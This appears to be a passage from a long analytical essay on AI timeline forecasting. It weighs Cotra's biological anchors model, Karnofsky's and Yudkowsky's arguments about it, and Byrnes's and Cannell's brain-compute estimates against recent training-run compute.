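Cotra's 5% weight matters even more than the adjustments. Even if she had left the anchor at 10^24, it could have added no more than five percentage points to the chance of AI by any date. She says the market argument lowered the anchor's probability by about 30%, or by "almost a factor of ~2" in another passage, so without that argument its weight would have been between 7% and 10%. The rest of her scepticism comes partly from the amount of data AI needs, which was already her reason for multiplying the anchor by 1,000. Lowering the weight for the same reason seems too harsh,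 because an anchor of 10^27 already allows for a great deal of extra data.

### What the model gives

To turn FLOP into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two or three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Epoch AI gives the resulting probabilities:

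| Date | Probability that compute for transformative AI is affordable |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | about 8% |
| Before 2050 | about 47% |
| Before 2100 | about 78% |

The model's median date for when the compute becomes affordable is 2052. Cotra expected the model to overstate the chance of advanced AI in the near term, because other obstacles could delay it, and to understate the chance later in the century, because researchers might have found cheaper methods by then.

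The median depends little on the more exotic anchors. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes it, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. They don't cancel out for early dates. On Cotra's trends, the largest training run of 2030 would use roughly 10^28 FLOP, so most of the 8% chance has to come from the lifetime anchor and the lowest part of the short-horizon one. Giving those two anchors half the total weight instead of a quarter would make the chance of AI before 2030 much higher, using the same neuroscience.

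### Karnofsky's defence

Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. Holden Karnofsky defends it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. (The work came from Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded.) He concedes that the model treats transformative AI as the product of one huge training run by trial and error, which he thinks is unlikely. It also treats compute as the only major obstacle, which is probably wrong.

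Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's model with climate models. As he understands them, climate models include every major influence on temperature, so their output is a best guess. Cotra's model omits factors that will almost certainly matter, so he combines it with informal reasoning about those factors to judge which probabilities would be hard to defend. He doesn't use it to find the most likely year.

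| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

Karnofsky's 50% for transformative AI by 2060 starts from how surprised he would be if it had not arrived by then. He would be "at least mildly surprised", which on most subjects, he says, would mean he thought it 60% to 65% likely. He lowers that to 50% because he thinks people who predict something so extraordinary have a significant burden of proof. Cotra's model therefore informs the number but doesn't determine it. Another reader could accept all of her estimates, feel no burden of proof and say 65%.

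Karnofsky puts the probability of advanced AI by 2036 at 10% at least, because Cotra describes plausible scenarios in which enough compute is affordable by then. He knows AI researchers who think the giant training runs she assumes are unnecessary. He also thinks she slightly understates the chance of a boom in which profitable AI attracts investment that pays for better AI.

He gives several reasons for not going above 50%. If long training tasks turn out to be important, there will hardly be enough compute by 2036. Even if there is, fifteen years may be too short to assemble the right data and training environments. An entirely new approach could avoid both problems, but he sees no particular reason to expect one so soon.

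Karnofsky's case for AI by 2060 is much stronger than his case against AI by 2036. He writes that developers will be "swimming in compute" by 2060, with enough for almost any training run that seems necessary. That argument can hold despite large mistakes about the brain. If Cotra's middle estimate is a thousand times too high, developers in 2060 will have even more compute to spare than he thinks. But the same mistake weakens his case against 2036, which depends on AI needing a lot of compute.

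Karnofsky's case against early dates assumes that training requires a minimum amount of compute, so it fails if some kind of training works with less. He doubts that long training tasks are needed. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of Cotra's report, he says its treatment of such tasks is "definitely erring in a conservative direction", meaning towards later dates. So he thinks Cotra probably overstates the only reason he gives for doubting a 2036 arrival that draws on the size of the brain. Building training environments may well be slow, but that doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's computation.

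METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates each task by how long a human expert needs to do it. As of late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their training used far less compute than the 3 × 10^34 FLOP of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, even allowing for better algorithms.

Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's results rule out a horizon of seconds, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is not yet AGI. This doesn't clearly follow, because METR measures the length of a task, while Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training. A model that learned largely by predicting the next word and can now do a day's programming looks more like a case of short-horizon training carrying over to long tasks, which was one of Cotra's own reasons for thinking the horizon might be short. This example doesn't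 settle how long the horizon is for transformative AI, which has to do much more than write software, but it makes a floor based on long horizons harder to defend.

The record so far fits this asymmetry. Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026, mainly because she greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Someone who ignored that chance would have dismissed what many forecasters now consider the most likely outcome. Karnofsky's range for 2036 did better, partly because 10% to 50% is wide enough to include most opinions.

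### Evolution as a ceiling

The evolution anchor is the closest thing in Cotra's report to an upper limit. She assumes that nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds and that a typical population over that time was 10^21 creatures, each computing about as much as a nematode, 10^4 FLOP/s. That gives 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP in total. Cotra thinks it about 90% likely that this much compute, or less, would be enough to train advanced AI with the methods of 2020. One of her reasons is that AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft, a task far beyond a nematode, with less computation than she estimates those creatures performed in one second.

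The 10^41 FLOP estimate leaves out the animals' environment, though, so it isn't a strict ceiling. A computer repeating evolution would also have to simulate food, predators, weather and chemistry. Cotra expects the environment to take much less compute than the AI being trained in it, which is plausible when the AI is the size of a human brain and the environment is a game. But her typical ancestor, a worm, uses only 10^4 FLOP/s. For her expectation to hold, each worm's share of the environment would have to run on less than that, and simulating a realistic patch of mud would take far more.

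Developers might manage with a crude simulated world, and Karnofsky considers the anchor very conservative because machine learning improves much faster than natural selection does. But that confidence rests on the success of machine learning rather than on evolution having once produced intelligence. The objection has little bearing on near-term AI, but it weakens the argument that AI is likely by 2100, where the anchor matters most. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the evolution anchor alone does not give a 50% chance of affordable compute until about 2090.

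### Cotra's later dates

Cotra rounded the model's median of 2052 to 2050 for her own forecast. By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040. She had also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030.

She now works at METR, and in January 2026 she published forecasts for the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research and development, 5% to AI that outperforms top human experts, and 2.5% to AI that could sustain itself without people. Near-full automation of AI research and development is a lower bar than transformative AI, because AI could automate AI research before it changed much else. Still, she thought it more likely within one year than her 2020 model had considered affordable compute for transformative AI before 2030. A month later, in *I underestimated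 AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her new forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

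## The case that brain compute says little about dates

A year after Cotra's report, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that nobody should use such a model to judge dates. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about advanced AI since the 1990s. The piece is an invented conversation in which he debates Moravec and an anonymous internet commenter, as well as a character called OpenPhil, who represents Cotra's employer. OpenPhil's lines are Yudkowsky's guesses at what his opponents would answer.

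His main complaint is that even a forecaster who knew exactly how much the brain computes would have almost no idea when AI will arrive, not that Cotra chose the wrong figure for the brain or the wrong weights for her anchors.

### Three factors

Yudkowsky treats the arrival of AGI as depending on three things:

- how much computing power is available each year
- how much people know each year about cognition and algorithms
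- how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge

Available hardware grows over time, while the hardware required for AGI falls as knowledge grows. AGI becomes possible when available hardware meets the requirement. Yudkowsky is confident that this will happen, but predicting the year requires knowing how available hardware will grow, how knowledge will grow, and how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge. People can plot only the first. An estimate of the brain's computation doesn't provide either of the other two, because it is a single data point about how much computation evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's.

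He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If the law is true, the minimum is now 200, and the smartest people have an IQ of 190, then the danger begins in fifteen years. But if the figure of 200 is a guess, the fifteen years is also a guess, even if the trend is reliable.

The history of AI gives Yudkowsky some support. When Moravec was writing in 1988, programmers wrote a chess program and then ran it, without a huge training phase. Even in 2007, a winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning contest, averaged the outputs of 107 separate models. Yudkowsky explains that its builders didn't train one much larger model because there was no standard way to get better results from far more compute. Moravec could hardly have included training compute in his forecast. Yudkowsky expects Cotra's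 quantities to become just as outdated, and suspects that some of them may not even apply to the first AGI.

A floor on the compute AGI requires is easier to defend than a predicted date, because the requirement only has to stay above some level until a given year. Yudkowsky has another character, Humbali, suggest such a bound. Humbali says AGI is unlikely while the best supercomputers manage only 10^7 operations per second, and likely to exist already once they reach 10^19. Yudkowsky replies that a range that wide could contain the right answer by coincidence, and that the whole approach is still misguided. But he never shows that the lower figure is wrong. It looks safe in practice, though supercomputers passed it decades ago, so it no longer rules anything out.

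### The 20-watt comparison

Yudkowsky argues that forecasts from brain compute rest on the inference that, because the brain uses a certain amount of some resource, AI will arrive when machines can have that amount. If this inference were valid in general, it would also work for electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

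The natural objection to comparing brains and computers by energy use is that they use energy in completely different ways. Neurons turn food into the energy to pump ions across their membranes, while chips switch currents with transistors. Yudkowsky answers that brains and computers will also use computation in completely different ways. He thinks comparing them by computation seems more reasonable only because nobody knows the details of how either one computes.

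Karnofsky responded three weeks later in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for one based on computation. Researchers would have to be able to separate useful power from waste, and have no better measure available. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power use, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of a brain's. He adds that people seem more likely to match the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power.

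More computation has made AI more capable for years, which is a good answer to the claim that the two comparisons are equally useless. A parody in *Biological Anchors* (2022) by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows why this matters. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and that ships are getting longer, and predicts spaceships for the year when ships are as big as the Moon. With a doubling time of eighteen years and a rough figure for the Moon's size, the answer is 2052, exactly Cotra's median, though Alexander admits to fudging the numbers. Making ships longer doesn't bring them any closer to space, whereas neural networks have kept getting better as they have grown.

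The insect comparison is weaker. Cotra thought that AlphaStar, which runs on about as much compute as a honeybee's brain, was about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander asks what they are supposed to be impressive at: "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" None of Karnofsky's conditions implies that AGI needs at least as much compute as the brain. They give reasons to expect AI to improve with compute, and AI could improve this way whether AGI needs a thousandth of the brain's compute or a thousand times as much.

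### Why a mind might need less computation than a brain

Yudkowsky is very confident that someone who really understood how to build minds could match a human mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to good use. He has two reasons from computer science.

One difference between brains and computers is speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that tasks the brain does as quickly as perception take no more than 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A computer chip can do billions of steps in a row each second, so it can imitate many slow processors by doing their work one piece after another. Many slow processors often can't imitate a fast one, because when each step needs the result of the one before, a thousand of them finish no sooner than one slow processor would. To go faster,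 they may have to work through many possibilities in advance and throw most of the results away.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a spreadsheet program on a computer that runs at 100 steps a second. The program might need a billion processors, mostly to look up stored results. It would need that many because the computer is so slow, not because spreadsheets inherently require so much hardware.

The other reason is precision. A circuit can add two 16-bit numbers exactly, but synapses are so noisy that doing the same sum reliably would take more of them than the circuit has transistors. It is much easier to imitate a noisy machine with a precise one than the reverse. Yudkowsky adds that evolution has had relatively little time to refine general intelligence, and that the brain is far from the physical limit in its use of energy. He concludes that the brain's software is not even 1% efficient.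 If so, e in the earlier formula, the share of the brain's computation that AI needs, could be below 0.01.

These are strong reasons to doubt that the brain, with its slow, noisy parts, uses the least computation that thinking requires. But the two asymmetries don't show how much less a machine could use. Fast serial steps help most on tasks where the brain does extra computation because it lacks them, whereas much of vision, for example, splits naturally into parallel work. Today's AI also runs mostly on highly parallel chips, often with low-precision arithmetic, so developers are not taking full advantage of either asymmetry.

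They also don't show when engineers will achieve these efficiency gains. Karnofsky understands Yudkowsky to expect AGI software to be well over 100 times as efficient as the brain's. Karnofsky wouldn't bet on that for AGI built in the coming decades, whatever is possible in principle. If the gains come slowly, a compute floor could therefore still hold for the next few years, despite Yudkowsky's argument. Anyone defending that floor would need evidence about the pace of research, the second of the three factors, which neuroscience doesn't provide.

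Yudkowsky is less dismissive of the idea that the brain computes more than people think. When his Moravec mentions the slow changes inside neurons that strengthen synapses, Yudkowsky says these could be surprisingly important. Humbali suggests that intelligence might require simulating every neurotransmitter (a chemical that carries signals between neurons). Yudkowsky accepts that copying a particular person might take that much detail, but finds it absurd to think intelligence in general would. So he can accept a much higher B, the brain's rate of computation, and still deny that AI needs all of it.

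### The ceiling dilemma

Yudkowsky says both that Cotra's estimate is uninformative and that it is predictably too high, because researchers will find methods that need less compute than the one she describes. He has an imagined OpenPhil point out that these claims conflict. If her method, or something close to it, would work with roughly the compute she estimates, then her estimate is informative as at least a soft ceiling, since better methods could only lower the requirement. If her method wouldn't work, AGI might need more compute than she thinks, so her estimate isn't predictably too high.

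Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and changes his position. He now claims that biological estimates provide very little information about when AGI will arrive and, separately, that his own model, which doesn't depend on them, puts it earlier than Cotra does. He declines to give years but admits that he acts like someone whose median is "well before 2050".

The concession resolves the conflict, but the claim that Cotra's dates are too late then rests on a model that readers can't inspect. Alexander describes his choice as whether to update towards "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it". He also thinks the objection about methods that need more compute is fairly strong. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took far more compute than whatever Moravec had in mind, and the next approach could take far more again.

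Karnofsky accepts the soft ceiling but complains that most of Yudkowsky's criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra doesn't make. She argues that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or a cheaper one, and she doesn't assume that deep learning will succeed. In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Adam Shimi objected that evolution and human research search for intelligence in such different ways that the compute one needs reveals little about the compute the other needs. Karnofsky answered that even when two methods are very different, it can be sensible to guess that the second will need no more compute than the first.

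That answer supports an upper bound on the compute needed but not a lower bound, since it gives no reason to think that engineers will need as much compute as evolution did.

Karnofsky also makes a concession that matters more for near-term AI. If someone expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to the brain, he doesn't think Cotra's report gives them a positive argument for changing their mind. His case against early dates would mostly be that the arguments for them are weak and that the people making them have the burden of proof. He does think the report helps rebut some brain-based forecasts of early AI, such as one that equates training an AI with a single human upbringing.

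This case depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Yudkowsky argues that being uncertain is no reason to expect AI later. Humbali, a character in his dialogue, tells him that since he might be wrong, he should spread his probability over more years, which would move his median later. Yudkowsky replies that a forecast with a median 50,000 years away is spread very widely, yet it implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which is a very confident prediction. He advises planning for no more than two years' warning. He writes that two years before the first powered flight, people were still saying it was fifty years off.

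He also mocks Cotra's median for being thirty years away, citing the writer Charles Platt's quip that AI forecasts always put it thirty years away. This is the weakest part of the essay. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and found that they matched Platt's rule poorly. The match improved only when he dropped every prediction later than 2100. A perfect match would be a reason to suspect forecasters of picking comfortable dates, but it still wouldn't show how much compute AI needs.

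### From evolution towards one brain

Near the end of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky suggests that people who insist on biological comparisons use two and watch the compute required for AGI move between them. In 1960, he imagines, researchers with an unlimited computer would have known no quicker way to get AGI than to evolve programs until some were intelligent, which would have taken 10^43 operations. (Cotra's figure for evolution is 10^41.) Researchers now have gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. He says this has moved the requirement ten orders of magnitude towards "the lower bound of the computation used by one brain", and he expects it to move further.

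Taken literally, this makes the brain's compute a lower bound on the requirement. The requirement would have fallen to about 10^33 FLOP and could fall another nine orders of magnitude before it reached 10^24 FLOP, the total for a human upbringing. People could then argue about how fast it was falling.

But that reading contradicts his confident claim that a mind can run on less computation than a brain. He calls the evolution and brain figures "two bad anchors" and admits that he is giving people who make several errors a way to get a slightly better answer. To illustrate how far progress could go, he imagines a future textbook that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer. Such a computer performed perhaps 10^8 operations per second, ten million times fewer than Cotra's central estimate for the brain. So "lower bound" is best read as the bottom of this particular scale, and he expects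 better knowledge eventually to bring the compute needed below it.

The textbook is a thought experiment, and he gives no evidence that anyone could write it, let alone soon. The ten orders of magnitude are the gap between two estimates that he rejects, not a measurement. That leaves only the claim that the compute required for AGI falls as people learn more, and nothing in his argument sets the brain's compute as a lower limit.

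### Compute as a driver of progress

Yudkowsky tests Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress against the past. If the compute required for a given task halves every two or three years, methods improved by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006, given 50 times the compute, should then match any AI of 2021. He thinks this is plainly false. By the same reasoning, 2006 methods should play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's champion Go program.

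The most popular comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* came from Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Yudkowsky's institute and Open Philanthropy. Shulman attributes progress in AI to compute, human research effort and time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few, and he thinks the growth in compute explains more of the progress. Extra compute also improves software, because researchers can run more experiments and use methods that would be pointless on smaller machines. He therefore thinks compute deserves "pride of place" in a forecast, alongside labour and time.

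Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that a constant amount of research effort still produces a growing stock of better algorithms, so slow growth in effort doesn't mean that algorithms matter little. She asked whether ELIZA-style chatbots, which follow simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu answered that each method has a range in which more compute helps, beyond which the returns fall steeply. A new method's main contribution is often to widen that range. Compute can then account for most of the measured improvement, even though the new method made that compute useful.

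Christiano's figures for chess show both effects. He looked at Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship. With modern algorithms, a team could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending less than a thousandth as much on compute. By that measure, hardware contributed far more. But if the goal is the standard of play in 2015, algorithms look much more important, because the old ones barely improve at that level however much compute they get.

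The chess case partly supports Yudkowsky's test. A forecaster in 1995 who asked how much compute 1995 methods needed to reach 2015-level play would have got an absurdly high number and a correspondingly late date. Cotra asked how much compute 2020 methods would need for transformative AI, so her estimate has the same weakness.

Shulman's view simplifies the three factors. If better methods tend to appear once researchers have enough compute to find them, knowledge roughly follows hardware, and forecasters have one less unknown. They still need to know how much compute is enough. Shulman's view is a good reason to watch the growth of compute, but expecting AGI when compute reaches the brain's level requires a separate reason.

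Alexander concludes that reading Cotra's report should change his mind by more than "literally zero". Shulman's comment strongly influenced him, and he finds a separate reason in Christiano's comparisons of natural and human-made things, which usually differ in efficiency by a few orders of magnitude. Cotra's dates were close to what he already believed, so he didn't try to work out how large the change should be.

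### The prediction that GPT would stall

As part of his case against a soft ceiling, Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he suspected the exact GPT architecture, scaled to what Cotra considered human size and trained with the techniques of the day, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better", though GPT-4 didn't exist yet. Karnofsky disagreed. He didn't expect the exact architecture to produce transformative AI either, but he thought something not too different was a strong contender, given enough compute and decades of further innovation.

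Nobody has run the exact experiment. Human size in Yudkowsky's essay means 3 × 10^14 adjustable numbers, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has, and developers have changed much besides size. But the broader expectation was wrong. Leading models have gone far beyond GPT-4 and can often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day. Astral Codex Ten reports that the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size and training, have mostly held. The one notable break in the trend it identifies since Cotra's report came around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation while answering a question.

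That change was important, but it is hard to call it the end of deep learning. Yudkowsky's own classification also suggests that it wasn't. He said that even a much better version of mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into parts and uses only some of them at a time, would still belong to deep learning. Many leading models now use the technique. He hadn't expected it to succeed, though he added that he wouldn't have drawn attention to a technique he thought promising.

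Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates did better. He argued that if deep learning was going to take until 2050, researchers would probably find something faster first, and if it wasn't, AGI would arrive before then anyway. Astral Codex Ten judges this "basically on the mark" because forecasts have moved to well before 2050. They moved because deep learning improved quickly, without the new approach he expected. Yudkowsky has since said that his critique was clearly correct in hindsight. That is fair for his view that Cotra's dates were too late, but less so for his doubts about the ceiling, because the success of systems descended from GPT makes it more likely that something like Cotra's method would work with enough compute.

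Astral Codex Ten draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. It holds that Cotra's method was sound and that her growth rates made the date wrong. With better rates, a later version of the model puts AGI around 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. This is some evidence against the claim that such models are worthless. But agreement with current opinion is a weak test while AGI has yet to arrive. And because the model's date moves by two decades when its growth rates change, it was never a secure reason to rule out the early dates.

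## The case that the floor has already been passed

Yudkowsky wanted forecasters to stop using the brain as a guide, but others do use it and conclude that computers have already caught up with the brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, argues this in detail in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimates a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, is enough to run human-level AGI at human speed.

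Byrnes uses "human-level" to mean as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient. The first AGI could therefore need far more compute than he estimates.

### From synapses to a graphics card

Byrnes starts from one of Carlsmith's methods, which counts how often a spike, the electrical pulse of a firing neuron, passes through a synapse. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second at each, the total is 10^13 to 10^15 a second. Byrnes narrows this to 10^13 to 10^14 because, as he reads the evidence, the figure of 10^15 synapses comes from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that treated every neuron like the richly connected pyramidal cells of the cortex.

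Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse. Byrnes is comfortable with 1, partly because of a model he finds plausible, in which a cortical neuron's synapses do little more than "and" and "or" operations. This gives a total of at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and an RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13.

He calls 10^14 "a very conservative upper bound", because imitating neurons should take much more computation than directly doing whatever the neurons achieve. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them would take orders of magnitude longer. In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it on a PC a thousand times faster than the console. Rougher imitations had played the same games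 on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, so the perfect one needed about a hundred times more computing power.

Byrnes would cut the brain's figure by perhaps the same factor, though he says he is "stating this without justification". His conclusion about the graphics card doesn't depend on this cut, which serves as a safety margin. But using Carlsmith's 100 FLOP per spike would use up the whole margin.

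Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s is a ceiling on the compute needed to run a human-level mind. If that much is enough, every correct floor on the compute needed must be at or below 10^14 FLOP/s, including floors nobody has proposed yet. That would be a much stronger result than passing one particular floor, but it also rests on a much stronger premise, since nobody has the software that would show 10^14 FLOP/s to be enough.

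### How much a brain stores

The AI's knowledge also has to fit in memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses held one byte, storing that data would take thousands of graphics cards. Byrnes argues that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of learned information.

He estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores information that language models also contain, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it contains a hundred times as much of this information as any person knows. A person would then store about 1 gigabyte of it in a tenth of the cortex, which implies that the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes.

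This means the brain uses roughly a thousand synapses for each bit. Byrnes finds that believable because synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. Each small patch of the visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a computer can apply one edge detector to the whole picture. An RTX 4090 could read all 10 gigabytes of the AI's knowledge 100 times a second.

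The comparison with GPT-3 is the weak point. One commenter objected that it assumes a 2022 language model already holds everything that human-level language requires, which is much of the dispute. In 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it could not hold the knowledge at the top of the new range. Byrnes kept his probabilities, saying he had already allowed for errors of that size.

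Jacob Cannell, who has made his own brain-based forecast, thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of memory. In his view, compressed knowledge takes more computation to use, and the cards reach their rated speed only on certain kinds of arithmetic. Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after hearing some of this. The disagreement hardly matters for whether advanced AI could arrive soon, because a technology company could easily afford a thousand cards, even if a hobbyist could not.

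Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that lets the brain run on little compute, and will make up for it by using far more. His estimate would then be correct about what is possible but far too low for the systems people build.

### Training without a data center

Brains use surprisingly similar amounts of computation for learning and for running. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites Karnofsky's suggestion that the same ratio might be several hundred million.

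Byrnes has no great explanation for a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Shulman has argued that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before then. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts it explains most of the gap, partly because he thinks the brain's capacity is much smaller than its synapse count suggests.

If AI could learn the way brains do, the floor on compute for training it would fall along with the floor for running it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that one gaming card would be enough both to train human-level AGI from scratch and to run it. He expects this AGI to use a different learning algorithm from language models, closer to the one in the cortex, that would need a thousandth of the compute developers used to train language models in 2022. He doesn't expect language models to reach human level, however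 much their developers improve them.

The arithmetic is tighter for training than for running. At 10^14 FLOP/s, twenty years of brain activity comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 24 years. A thousandth of PaLM's training compute is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which the card could do in about a year. So training on one card depends on much of the hundredfold saving that Byrnes didn't justify. He expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, because developers would split the work between chips. Finishing the smaller total in two weeks would take about 25 cards.

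Byrnes still thinks AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away. He attributes the whole delay to a missing idea, not to hardware. Neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of how the cortex works, and the simulations built on them are toy models.

One reader replied that if language models aren't the route to AGI, that is a reason to relax, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another answered that experiments at the right scale have only just become cheap, estimating a human lifetime's computation at very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP and its price at about $200,000. Even so, the second reader didn't think such considerations alone should raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. That seems a sensible way to use a floor that has been passed, because cheap experiments make a discovery more likely but don't show when it will happen.

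### Birds, aeroplanes and brains

Cheap experiments will only help if an AI can be much simpler than a brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argues that the brain's complexity, efficiency and mystery are almost no evidence against that possibility. Evolution typically produces complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would serve people nearly as well. He says the brain would look exactly as it does even if transformative AI required only a plain neural network ten times the brain's size.

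Kokotajlo's example is flight. A bird is far more intricate than an early aeroplane, but nobody had to reproduce its feathers or muscles to fly. Once engines could match a bird's power, inventors solved the remaining problems quickly. He treats computation as equivalent to engine power, and concludes that the amount a human brain performs in a lifetime is a reasonable milestone for AI, though he calls his evidence for this weak.

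The argument about complexity is convincing. It answers objections based on OpenWorm, for instance, because failing to copy a worm's nervous system is little evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that crawls. There is less evidence for the milestone. In flight, success came soon after one key quantity reached the natural level, but that is a single case, chosen because it fits. A reader of Kokotajlo's argument asked whether other inventions followed the same pattern, which is the right test. It could start by comparing cameras with eyes, or solar panels with leaves.

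In 2022, Cannell came closer to a test by ranking 17 brains, parts of brains and artificial networks by the total computation each had used in learning. He argued that the ranking roughly matches their abilities.

| System | Computation used in learning (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm brain | 10^11 |
| Honeybee brain | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, an early image classifier | 5 × 10^17 |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 |
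| Cat brain | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven brain | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a network that plays the game Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

Cannell extended the trend and expected AI to become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He accepted that AGI might require new algorithms, but he thought ideas were plentiful and progress was limited by the hardware available to test them.

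The order of the animals is fairly uncontroversial, but comparing them with the networks takes a lot of judgment. Cannell places VPT's intelligence somewhere between a cat's and a raven's, and it is hard to say what would show him wrong. He also includes the computers behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which had performed 5 × 10^28 operations, thousands of times his figure for a human, and learned nothing. His rule excludes such cases because it covers only systems with efficient designs and learning methods, so it still depends on the missing software.

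### A lifetime of computation and actual training runs

Google's PaLM had passed Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP by 2022. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 500 times the unadjusted anchor.

How far that exceeds the floor depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. The table assumes that AI needs all of this computation (e = 1) over a learning period of 10^9 seconds.

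| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Source of the figure | Minimum training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 10^23 | 5,000 times |
| 10^15 | Cotra's central estimate | 10^24 | 500 times |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's best-supported range | 10^26 | 5 times |
| 10^20 | Low end for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^29 | 1/200 |

Developers rarely publish these totals, so Epoch AI often has to estimate them. It expects even the figures it labels "Speculative" to be within a factor of 30. If its Grok 4 estimate were 30 times too high, the true figure would be below 10^26 FLOP but still about 17 times 10^24. The true record may also be higher. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that Anthropic used about 10^27 FLOP to train its 2026 model Mythos.

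Compute on this scale is also no longer rare. At the 2023 rental price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. GPT-4's training used more than Cannell's 10^25 FLOP three years before the earliest date he gave for humanlike AI, and GPT-4 was not humanlike AI. But he expected the breakthrough once many research teams had routine access to that much compute. They gained that access more recently, so his forecast is still open.

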